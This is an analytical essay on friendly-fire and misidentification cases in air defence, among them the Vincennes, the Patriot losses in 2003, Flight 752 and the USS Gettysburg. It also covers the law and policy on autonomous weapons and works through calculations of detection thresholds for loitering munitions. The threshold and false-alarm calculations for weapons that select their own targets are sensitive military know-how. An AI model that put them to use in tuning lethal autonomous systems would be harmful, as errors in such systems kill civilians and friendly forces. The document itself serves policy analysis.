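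The captain, Will Rogers, had reasons to think this aircraft was unusual. It took off four minutes after his ship had opened fire on Iranian gunboats, and it flew towards him from an airfield that airliners shared with fighters. Iran had recently moved F-14s there, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. The base rate for such an aircraft was surely higher than one in 38,000, but nobody could have known how much higher. F-14s from the airfield had also flown patrols that week without attacking anyone, so even if this aircraft had been an F-14, it might not have attacked.

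The ship's radar data were accurate. The tapes show an aircraft climbing steadily inside its assigned airway and sending a civilian code. But the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which queries an aircraft's transponder and reads the coded reply, briefly picked up a military code. That code may have come from a plane on the ground, because the operator had left the equipment set to the airfield's distance. A sailor then looked for the flight in the published schedule but didn't find it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this oversight partly to the dark room, a change of time zone and the flight's late departure.

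In the last minutes, a petty officer kept reporting that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, although his console should have shown it climbing. Medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which the mind rejects data that contradict what it expects.

The threshold for firing was low. After the 1987 attack on the USS *Stark*, the warship whose crew had silenced its alarm, new rules allowed captains to fire without waiting to be shot at. The *Vincennes* crew had labelled the aircraft "unidentified assumed hostile" before anyone called it an F-14. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the captain could suspect a link to the gun battle "until proved otherwise. The proof never came." This reverses the usual default by treating a lack of evidence as a reason to fire.

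The earlier formula for the posterior threshold gives a rough idea of what the rule should have been. Suppose only lives count, a missed attack would kill 37 people, as on the *Stark*, and a false alarm would kill 290. The captain should then fire only if the probability of an attack exceeds 290/(290 + 37), or 89%. If an attack could kill as many people as the airliner carried, the threshold is 50%. If an attack would kill 37 but the aircraft is certainly an F-14 with a crew of two, the threshold falls to 2/(2 + 37), or about 5%. Labeling the airliner an F-14 therefore made an attack seem more likely and a mistake seem less harmful.

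Crowe thought the label had changed little, because the crew would have treated an unidentified aircraft the same way. That may be true under the rule in force, but it is a reason to criticize the rule.

Several people could have prevented the attack. Rogers had planned to fire at a range of 20 nautical miles but held off because the aircraft was not sending out military radar signals. While he waited, he received false reports that the aircraft was descending. The officer who advised him on air threats could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him, but trusted the people reporting it. The task force commander's approval was not an independent check, because he gave it after the ship told him that an F-14 was approaching.

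General George Crist, the regional commander, wrote that the report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have decided the outcome. Either way, waiting helped less than it should have, because the later reports came from people who had already made up their minds.

### The Patriot in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot is a ground-based missile system. In its automatic mode, it detects and classifies targets and fires at them unless a person stops it.

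The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reported that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days. Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in that time. That is more than 4,000 friendly flights for every real target. About 60 batteries were watching, so the board put the number of possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) notes that US units made only 11 engagements in all. Two of these, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft, even though two losses in 41,000 sorties is only one in 20,500. With nine real missiles to engage, the batteries could have shot down no more than one friendly aircraft in about 450,000 sorties if 99% of their engagements were to be correct.

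The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait early on 23 March when the Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The main account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world and were broad enough for the descending aircraft to meet them. British investigators thought the criteria should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have.

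The battery queried the Tornado's IFF transponder and got no reply. The transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, and nothing in the cockpit had warned the Tornado's crew. The battery could also have used a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode, but had not loaded the codes. Its main communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it had only a radio relay through another battery. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

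A transponder's silence is weaker evidence of an enemy than it seems when friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles. Suppose a friendly aircraft fails to reply to one query in 100 and an enemy missile never replies. Silence then multiplies the odds of an enemy missile by 100. If the odds were one to 4,000 before the query, they rise only to one to 40, a probability of about 2%. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF mode had "performed very poorly" and that exercises had already shown the problem, so the failure rate may have been much higher than one in 100.

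After the Tornado was lost, commanders tried to add a second check by keeping the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned them to "ready". According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), this check failed when electromagnetic interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare for an attack and not knowing that the order would cause the system to fire. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired and destroyed the F/A-18.

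An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer could have ended the engagement after the launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. The Army had trained the crews to react quickly and trust the system, and they had done so. The general who asked Hawley to investigate described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Earlier Army tests had shown that the software misclassified aircraft, but the operators' training did not cover this.

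The physicist Theodore Postol argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that a Patriot had no reason to fire at any aircraft, because Iraq's air force was not flying. He was right about the base rate, but a rule against attacking aircraft would have saved neither plane, because the software had classified both as missiles. The rule would have had to cover the whole process, including the chance that the software had misclassified an aircraft as a missile.

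The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, fixing IFF and sharing more data between air defence systems. More operator control alone would probably not have saved the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down had a minute to hold fire, but nearly everything they could see supported the software's classification.

### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air defence unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation, but it had not closed its airspace. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, groups the case with Iran Air 655 and the Patriot losses.

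According to Iran's accident investigators, the crew had moved the mobile launcher without realigning it properly, so the directions it displayed were wrong by 107 degrees. The airliner had come from the airport, but it seemed to the operator to be approaching from another direction. The operator tried to reach a command centre, got no answer and fired without permission. An Iranian general said the operator had mistaken the aircraft for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide.

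The threshold in force therefore required a superior's approval, which should have been a strong safeguard. It failed because the operator went ahead without an answer. A rule that requires approval needs a default for when the communications link is broken, and here the default should have been to hold fire.

This account comes mostly from Iran, which fired the missiles. Canadian investigators, who had no access to Iran's witnesses, found no evidence in 2021 that the attack was planned, but they considered Iran's explanation incomplete. If the misalignment happened as described, it would have made every direction the operator saw wrong. Looking at the display for longer would not have revealed the mistake, but comparing the display with the airport's list of departures might have.

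### USS *Gettysburg*

On the night of 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two American F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members ejected. The other passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

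Real threats were fairly common here. Seck (2025) reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that Houthi forces in Yemen had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. They had also fired drones and anti-ship missiles at the *Truman*'s group that night. But the two jets were on their way to land on the carrier, and aircraft approaching a carrier are usually friendly.

The *Gettysburg*'s crew believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, and tagged the two jets as "unknown". The crew was wrong about the base rate. If no friendly aircraft are in the air, any remaining aircraft must be an enemy, and even a 99% threshold permits an attack.

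The equipment that could have corrected the belief was not working properly. IFF had failed intermittently for weeks, and the people on watch did not know it was failing that night. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) cites an account that the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average. Link 16, the radio network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. A helicopter landing had reduced the ship's own radar coverage until shortly before the ship fired, and the radar plane overhead also had problems.

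If the ship's equipment cannot receive transponder replies, friendly and enemy aircraft both appear silent, so the silence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence either way. A crew that thinks the equipment works may treat the silence as strong evidence that an aircraft is hostile, and will do so for every friendly aircraft in range. This may help explain why the ship also targeted a third jet, although it did not fire at that one.

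The U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the misidentification to too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning people did not challenge a wrong decision firmly enough. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had not helped plan that day's strikes on Yemen.

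People had chances to stop the attack, but few used them. TWZ reports that the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. Seck reports that someone said "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, and that a watch officer gave no order to hold fire until almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The investigators judged that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him. The Navy has since found similar IFF software problems on other ships and spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the weapon system.

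### Losses in 2026

On 2 March 2026, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during the war with Iran. US Central Command described the losses as apparent friendly fire by Kuwaiti air defences. All six crew members survived. An F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) counts at least four US fighters lost to apparent friendly fire in the conflict.

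Central Command attributed the loss of the F-16 to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. The pilot ejected and was in good condition. The Pentagon now uses that phrase instead of "friendly fire", according to The Daily News' *‘Incorrect targeting’ cited in US jet crash* (2026). The investigation is still open, and officials have not explained what the attacking aircraft's sensors showed or whether software helped choose the target, so this wrong attack does not yet provide evidence about what causes such attacks.

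The three deaths in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 involved a different kind of error. According to a New York Times report of 24 August, cited in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), Russian operators had programmed a small drone to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. The drone had no link to its operators and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. It failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians.

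People had chosen the type of target before launch, and nobody could correct the drone afterwards. It hit something on the way, and the published account does not suggest that it mistook the civilians for fuel tanks. A stricter threshold for recognising fuel tanks would therefore probably have made no difference, but a rule about where the drone could fly, or a better way of avoiding buildings, might have helped.

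Castellanos-Jankiewicz also describes an attack near Bakhmut two years earlier, in which ten autonomous Ukrainian drones killed at least two soldiers. The drones' maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said that AI had identified the targets, and added, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". If the system attacks nearly everything in an area, the safety of civilians depends mostly on the person who selects the area. The base rate of targets is 100% in a field with only soldiers in it, but it falls if anyone else enters.

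### Which mistakes a higher threshold would have prevented

The investigated cases have several causes in common, and a stricter threshold would have helped with only some of them.

| Cause | Where it appeared | Effect of a stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats were rare | Iran Air 655, both Patriot losses | Fewer wrong attacks, but possibly more misses |
| Criteria were too broad | Tornado | Narrower criteria would probably have excluded it |
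| The crew expected an attack | Iran Air 655, Flight 752, *Gettysburg* | Helps only if some doubt remains |
| Identification equipment had failed | Tornado, *Gettysburg* | Little, unless the crew allows for the failure |
| Data or reports were false | Iran Air 655, F/A-18 in 2003, Flight 752 | Little, if the false data look convincing |
| Time was short | All five | Helps if waiting brings new evidence |

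The Tornado shootdown is the clearest case for a stricter threshold. The Patriots successfully engaged eight and probably all nine of the ballistic missiles, and narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles would not have changed how they classified ballistic missiles. The Patriot crew could also have raised the threshold by waiting, since the aircraft's flight path would soon have provided more evidence.

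Expectation is harder to deal with because it is partly justified. A crew warned that an attack is likely should assume a higher base rate. But the *Vincennes* crew seems to have counted its warnings twice, first in judging an F-14 more likely and again in reading the ambiguous signals that were supposed to test that judgment. If a warning justifies raising the odds tenfold, but also leads a crew to treat each of two neutral signals as raising them another tenfold, the crew's odds rise a thousandfold instead of tenfold.

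Raising the threshold from 90% to 95% does not help when a crew is confident and wrong. Ramos (2026) gives an example from Afghanistan in *We Shot the Wrong People*. In 2009, Ramos's platoon heard on intercepted radio that enemy fighters were approaching. Snipers reported movement and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and two American soldiers were wounded. The three sources agreed but were probably not independent, because soldiers who have just heard that the enemy is near may interpret any movement as the enemy.

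Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but argues from this experience that a person should make the final decision in close ground combat. Ramos adds that AI might have helped that day by pointing out contradictions. The story supports the point about AI better than the argument for human judgment, because a person made the final decision and had human observers to rely on.

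Equipment failures limit how confident a crew should be that a target is an enemy. Suppose that one friendly aircraft in 1,000 looks exactly like an enemy missile because a transponder, display or data link has failed. A reading from that equipment can then multiply the odds of an enemy by at most 1,000. With 4,000 friendly aircraft for each enemy, the odds can reach at most one to four, a probability of 20%. A crew that allowed for such failures would be safer because it would estimate its own errors better. It would hold fire at any threshold above 20%, whereas a crew that trusted the equipment completely could be almost certain of an enemy and fire at any threshold.

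This suggests that a crew or a machine should check that its equipment is working before it calculates a probability. Software could require more evidence when IFF has received no replies for an hour, or not count a missing reply as evidence until a known friendly aircraft has answered. After the loss of the Tornado, a senior British commander recommended a similar check, in which every aircraft would exchange an IFF query and reply with a controller after take-off.

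Most uses of a waiting munition also involve less time pressure than these cases. The captain of the *Vincennes* feared that his ship would be hit if he waited. A munition circling above a lorry is usually in no such danger and can often look again, though it may lose the lorry. The main argument for a low threshold in air defence therefore applies weakly, if at all, to a munition that searches for vehicles, unless the vehicle is about to attack someone.

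### Attacks that got through

Crews also mistake hostile aircraft for friendly ones. On 28 January 2024, a hostile drone hit Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding dozens of people. *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) gives a preliminary account from two unnamed officials, who said the drone flew in low while an American drone was returning. They said nobody tried to shoot it down because the crew may have confused the two.

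The right threshold for firing at Tower 22 would have been low, because shooting down the wrong drone would have destroyed an unmanned aircraft, while missing an attack killed three people. If losing a drone is one-hundredth as bad as letting such an attack through, the base should fire whenever the probability of an attack exceeds about 1%. At that threshold, it could lose up to 99 of its own drones for each attack it stopped. Those losses would be worthwhile under this assumption, but a commander would find it hard to keep accepting them. The threshold would have to rise whenever an approaching aircraft might be manned.

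A lower threshold might not have saved the soldiers. If the crew felt sure that the drone was theirs, they may have put the probability of an attack below 1%. A confident misidentification can therefore cause a miss even when the threshold is low. A reliable way to recognise the returning drone would have helped the crew avoid both missing an attack and shooting down their own drone.

Some attacks get through whatever the detection threshold is, because the sensor receives no signal from the target. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance (2026) describes an Iranian F-5 that bombed Camp Buehring in Kuwait after flying too low for the Patriot radar to detect.

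A long wait can cause a miss. In February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after a Patriot battery failed to engage it. Ding (2024) cites the US General Accounting Office's inquiry into the software and argues that the way militaries developed such systems "set end-users up to fail". The battery had been running for more than 100 hours, and a rounding error in its clock had grown to about a third of a second, so the software searched the wrong part of the sky for the Scud. Restarting the computer would have reset the error. A munition that waits for nine hours needs tests at least that long, because a fault like this would not appear in a ten-minute trial.

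An earlier Defense Science Board task force, which met through the autumn of 1995, concluded that forces can never prevent fratricide entirely and have to reduce it to a practical minimum. That aim is reasonable if the force also counts the attacks that a stricter rule lets through. The rules adopted after the attack on the *Stark* show what can happen when a force sets its threshold in response to the latest disaster. The Navy responded to that miss by making it easier for ships to fire, and a false alarm followed 14 months after the attack.

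### The missing denominator

Investigators study incidents in which something went wrong and rarely examine cases in which a crew saw an ambiguous aircraft and correctly held fire, so the published cases cannot show how often crews make mistakes. These cases can also make ordinary conditions look like causes. If the *Gettysburg*'s identification systems really failed 11 times a day, most failures did not lead anyone to shoot at a friendly jet. To measure how much a failure raises the risk, investigators would need to know how often crews made correct decisions with and without a failure.

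A few correct refusals to fire appear in the reports by chance. The day before the *Vincennes* fired, another American ship, the USS *Halsey*, warned away an Iranian F-14 without shooting at it. The *Gettysburg* did not fire at the third jet. In June 1988, a British Airways flight turned in response to a warning from the USS *Halyburton* and nearly collided with another airliner. Even a warning can be dangerous, and this one would probably have attracted little notice if the two aircraft had been further apart.

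The Patriot record from 2003 is unusual because the numbers of engagements and sorties are both public, but two mistakes are too few for precise estimates. Under the same conditions, the true share of wrong engagements could plausibly have been anywhere from about 2% to 52%, and the true loss rate anywhere from about one in 170,000 sorties to one in 5,700. For the 2026 war, published accounts of the four fighter losses do not include the number of flights or engagements. Three of the four were lost on the same day, so they may count as one mistake with a common cause.

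Autonomous munitions could make this problem worse. A ship keeps radar tapes, and Fogarty's team could reconstruct which buttons the *Vincennes* crew had pressed. The debris of a munition that flew without a data link and destroyed itself may reveal what kind of chip it carried, but not how many lorries it passed over or how close each came to the detection threshold. Engineers could have the munition transmit a short log whenever it has a connection, or store one in a part likely to survive. Without such records, an army would learn only about the wrong attacks that someone on the ground survived to report or came to investigate.

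## What weapons rules require

Mistakes like these are one reason governments have spent more than a decade discussing rules for weapons that choose their own targets. The law of armed conflict, American policy and the Red Cross's recommendations use words such as "feasible" and "acceptable" rather than setting a minimum probability that an object is a target or a maximum rate of false attacks. They also limit where, when and against what a weapon may operate.

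### Verification and doubt

The main legal text is the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 requires people who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. Article 50 requires them to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52 creates a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States, Israel and Iran have not, but the Red Cross regards the duty to verify as customary law that binds everyone. The Pentagon added a presumption of civilian status to its law of war manual in 2023.

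The protocol does not define how much doubt protects a person. If any doubt did, the posterior threshold would be 100%, and no sensor whose scores for targets and harmless objects overlap could meet it. If an attacker only had to think the person was more likely than not a target, the threshold would be 50%. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the rule on persons applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after an assessment, and that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect troops. Where one object in 1,000 is a target, a 50% threshold requires a likelihood ratio of 999, and a 99% threshold requires one of about 99,000.

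Doubt depends on what the attacker believes after using all the available information, so the rule works as a threshold on the posterior probability that a detected object is a target. Setting a munition's software to a confidence of 0.9 does not satisfy the rule, because that setting usually doesn't account for how rare targets are.

How much verification is feasible depends on the circumstances, including military ones. A waiting munition usually has time to check a target again, so the duty to verify seems to require a second check whenever it could provide new evidence.

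### The American directive

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Designers have to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not require a person to approve each attack. Three senior officials have to approve most such weapons before development and again before use.

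The directive comes close to a numerical standard in two places. It gives the under secretary for research a role in establishing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but contains no figures. It also explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", rather than never attacking. This describes the tradeoff between false alarms and misses but omits the weights needed to set a threshold.

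The directive requires weapons to complete engagements within a time frame and geographic area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get more operator input. That is a sensible default for a munition that has lost its data link. But the directive sets no maximum number of hours or square kilometres, so a commander who intends a nine-hour search over a whole province could comply.

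Some less prominent provisions affect error rates more directly. A homing missile counts as semi-autonomous, and is exempt from the senior review, if its crew follows procedures that make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets are in view when its seeker switches on. These procedures raise the base rate. A munition that searches for any tank of a certain model doesn't qualify, because the directive does not treat a type of target as a specific group. An approved weapon also needs a new review if its intended environment or targets change substantially. This requirement fits the test results, in which software that worked in one place often failed in another.

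Supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden attacks are exempt from the senior review if they engage only materiel targets (objects such as incoming missiles). The exemption would generally cover air defence systems like the Patriot, which are the kind of system with the best-documented mistakes. Exempt systems still have to go through testing.

The 2023 text may not last. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update by 3 September and a review every year after that. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the new version would prevent friendly fire, and warned that adversaries might trigger incidents by manipulating weapons that the US had fielded in haste.

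### The Red Cross and the UN experts

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limiting the types of target, such as by allowing only objects that are military by nature, and the duration, area and scale of use. It also recommends keeping these weapons away from places where civilians are present and requiring human supervision with time to intervene, but it does not specify an error rate.

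In August 2026, the ICRC (2026) urged a UN expert group working under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to keep the definition of autonomous weapons in its draft report, and drew attention to the draft's prohibitions. The group's earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defined these weapons as ones that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. A Harpy that attacks a radar on its own would meet this definition. The earlier draft's standard for control, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", was qualitative.

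The group adopted its final report on 4 September, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judges that the report understates the group's progress but is a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations. Løvold, in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), calls the report heavily watered down. Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that it fails to close the accountability gap for weapons that operate unobserved. Once jamming cuts the link to a drone, people can influence what it does only through the choices they made before launch.

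### How limits on time, area and target type reduce errors

The differences between weapons on sale illustrate the case for limits. Bode and Watts found that loitering munitions designed to attack people have flight times of 15 minutes to six hours and ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. A circle with a radius of 50 kilometres has 100 times the area of one with a radius of 5 kilometres, so if harmless objects are equally dense in both, it contains 100 times as many.

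Limits can reduce the number of false targets a munition meets and raise the base rate. Suppose a district contains 10,000 vehicles, ten of which are targets, and eight of those ten are in an assembly area with 92 harmless vehicles. The table uses the earlier system, with a hit rate of 93% and a false alarm probability of 7%.

| Where the system searches | Targets | Harmless vehicles | True alarms | False alarms | True share of alarms |
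|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole district | 10 | 9,990 | 9.3 | 699 | 1.3% |
| A tenth of the district, chosen at random | 1 | 999 | 0.9 | 70 | 1.3% |
| Assembly area | 8 | 92 | 7.4 | 6.4 | 54% |

Searching a random tenth of the district cuts both false and true alarms by 90%. Searching only the assembly area cuts false alarms by 99% but true alarms by just 20%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from knowing where the targets are rather than from searching a smaller area.

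Limiting the search area may not prevent a wrong attack, and it works best together with a strict threshold. A munition that strikes on its first alarm would almost certainly strike a harmless vehicle in either of the first two rows, whether the search produces 699 false alarms or 70. With the stricter criterion of 3.80 from the d′ = 3 example, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 50% for the whole district and about 7% for a tenth of it.

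Time limits have the same effect as the random tenth when a munition keeps flying over new ground. They also raise the share of attacks that are correct when the ground may contain no targets, because late alarms are then the least likely to be real. They have much less effect if the same barn or tractor causes most of the false alarms, or if an army responds to a three-hour limit by launching three times as many munitions.

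Limits on target type reduce the number of objects that the software can mistake for a target. If a system looks for five kinds of vehicle, and each search has an independent 1% chance of mistaking a given harmless object for its target, the combined false alarm probability is 4.9%. Restricting the system to one kind lowers it to 1%. If the targets are military by nature, such as tanks, the software also doesn't have to determine what an ordinary lorry is being used for, although a tank can still be a decoy or belong to a friendly army.

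All these limits depend on information that can go out of date. After the planner draws the map, refugees may drive into the assembly area or the targets may leave it. A munition that navigates by satellite may also stray outside its permitted area if jamming gives it a false position.

### Can a machine afford to wait?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that autonomous weapons could eventually follow the law better than soldiers. A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold fire when identification is uncertain. Arkin also hopes robots could avoid "scenario fulfillment", the habit of fitting data to expectations, which may have misled the crew of the *Vincennes*. He has supported a moratorium until the technology meets a high standard.

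The formula for the posterior threshold supports the first part of this argument. Suppose a guard sees someone approach who may be about to shoot. If the guard's death and the wrongful killing of a civilian are equally bad, the guard should fire when the probability of an attack exceeds 50%. If the guard is a robot whose loss is a thousandth as bad as a death, and nobody else is in danger, the threshold rises to 99.9%. On these assumptions, the robot should hardly ever fire.

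But a robot will hold its fire this way only if someone programs it to. Many weapons protect people or attack things that threaten them, so failing to attack a real target can still get people killed. A designer who counts an unused expendable munition as wasted will also make it less selective as its fuel runs out. Arkin's argument shows that a higher threshold is often acceptable, but not that armies will choose one or that sensors can supply enough evidence to reach it.

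### A probability and a particular person

Other critics think that no threshold would be high enough, because the law requires a judgement about the particular person or vehicle. Even a correct probability can seem irrelevant to that judgement. Suppose that 95 of the 100 vehicles in a valley are military. Each then has a 95% chance of being a target before anyone has looked at it, so a munition with a posterior threshold of 91% could attack one at random. It could even attack a vehicle whose appearance was 1.8 times as likely for a civilian vehicle as for a military one, because the probability that the vehicle was military would still be just above 91%.

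Legal philosophers have long discussed a similar problem in courts, which hesitate to convict or fine someone only because most people in the same place broke the rules. The objection matters in practice here because area limits work by raising the base rate. The better the limit, the more an identification depends on where the vehicle is rather than on anything about the vehicle itself.

An army could partly meet the objection by setting two thresholds, one for the final probability and one for the evidence from the object itself. The second would rule out attacks based on location alone. Using two thresholds would not satisfy people who think a human must take responsibility for each killing. Their opponents can point out that human judgement also rests on uncertain evidence, and that people misidentified aircraft in the Gulf and the Red Sea. Still, a person can notice when a situation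 fits none of the expected categories, and others can later ask that person to explain the decision.

### Whether existing law is enough

Russia and the United States, among others, argue that existing law is enough, as ThePrint reported in March 2026. They have a good statistical argument, because the best threshold depends on the consequences of each error. In the *Vincennes* case, plausible assumptions put it anywhere from about 5% to 89%. A single threshold set by law would be too strict in some attacks and too lax in others, but a duty to act reasonably allows the threshold to vary. On this view, commanders remain responsible for the weapons they launch, and states should test those weapons thoroughly.

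Castellanos-Jankiewicz replies that criminal liability requires intent tied to a specific attack, while the operators of an autonomous drone may have chosen only a category of target. A munition that flies without a data link adds a more technical difficulty, because its commander makes the last human judgement before launch, perhaps hours before the attack and without seeing the target. The commander can verify little except the area and the weapon's record. Deciding whether a launch is reasonable therefore requires an estimate of how often the munition would be wrong in that area, but existing rules do not require anyone to produce one.

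States took up the dispute at the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Earlier that week, a clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, according to Løvold. Jurist cites a campaign group's count that 98 of the convention's 128 parties supported a binding instrument or were open to one. But the convention works by consensus. At about 2 a.m. on the last day, the text still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 both had been removed.

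States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, but left open whether it will be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The instrument could still include limits on time, area and targets, but any one state can block them.

### Why aviation has numbers

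Civil aviation regulators in Europe and the United States do set failure rates. Their guidance for large aircraft calls for any failure that would probably destroy the aircraft to have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators derived this figure from accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. Aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these accidents, or about one per ten million flight hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate among them.

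Test flights could not confirm such a rate. By the rule of three, it would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Aviation engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts and the chance that backups fail together. They don't assign a probability to software mistakes, and rely on strict development procedures to limit them. Recognition software would be even harder to include in the calculation, because most of its errors depend on what its sensors pick up and can occur when every part is working.

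The CCW sets numerical limits for some mines, which also wait for their targets. Its 1996 rules allow no more than 10% of the anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter to fail to self-destruct within 30 days. After 120 days, no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine. States can therefore agree on failure rates for weapons, at least when the failure is mechanical and testers can count it on a range. The rules set no numerical limit on how many of a mine's victims may be civilians.

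A maximum rate of false attacks would be harder to agree on and to check. The rate changes with the traffic in an area and with the enemy's decoys, and armies would be reluctant to publish a threshold that an enemy could design decoys to exceed. Governments may also not want to publicly endorse a tolerated number of wrong attacks, although any threshold they use implies one. They have accepted similar figures internally. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for strikes that they expected to kill about 30 or more civilians. That figure covered bystanders near a target the planners believed was real, but not the chance that they had chosen the wrong target.

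## Calculating a threshold for a waiting system

A hypothetical case shows how to derive a threshold from a tolerated level of harm. Suppose a commander accepts a 1% chance that a munition makes a false attack during a six-hour mission, or about ten false attacks in 1,000 missions. The munition attacks on its first alarm. Its software discards everything that plainly isn't a vehicle and inspects the remaining 200 target-like objects an hour, or 1,200 over the mission.

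### From 1% per mission to a score

The exponential formula for at least one false alarm gives the highest rate r that the commander can accept:

1 − exp(−6r) = 0.01, so r ≈ 0.0017 false alarms per hour

That is one false alarm in about 600 hours. At 200 objects an hour, the false alarm probability is about 8 in a million per object. If the scores of harmless objects follow a bell curve, the threshold has to be 4.3 standard deviations above their average.

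The hit rate depends on where the targets' scores lie relative to the threshold. With d′ = 3, the average target scores 1.3 standard deviations below the threshold, and the system finds about 10% of the targets it inspects. With d′ = 5, the average target scores 0.7 standard deviations above it, and the system finds about 76%. The table shows the same calculation for other mission lengths, with the same 1% chance of a false attack.

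| Mission | False alarms allowed per million objects | Threshold | Found at d′ = 3 | Found at d′ = 4 | Found at d′ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50 | 3.9 | 19% | 54% | 87% |
| 6 hours | 8.4 | 4.3 | 10% | 38% | 76% |
| 9 hours | 5.6 | 4.4 | 8% | 35% | 73% |

A mission nine times as long raises the threshold by only half a standard deviation. The bell curve falls so steeply this far from its centre that this increase removes eight in nine false alarms.

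By the rule of three, testers need 300 complete missions without a false alarm to support each figure with 95% confidence. That takes about 300 hours for the one-hour figure, 1,800 hours for the six-hour figure and 2,700 hours for the nine-hour figure.

### If the tail is heavier

Nobody knows whether the bell curve holds at 4.3 standard deviations. If the harmless scores had the same average and standard deviation but exponential tails, the threshold would have to rise from 6.5 for a one-hour mission to 8.1 for a nine-hour one, and even a system with d′ = 5 would find almost nothing. If the tail fell off as the inverse cube of the score, which is slower still, the threshold would have to double between one hour and nine.

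A few lookalikes can cause a similar problem. Suppose the bell curve is right for nearly all harmless objects, but one in 10,000 is a lookalike whose score follows the same distribution as a real target's. Any threshold that accepts a share h of the targets also accepts a share h of the lookalikes, so the false alarm probability is at least h/10,000. To keep it under 8.4 in a million, the system can accept at most about 8% of the targets, however high d′ is for the other objects.

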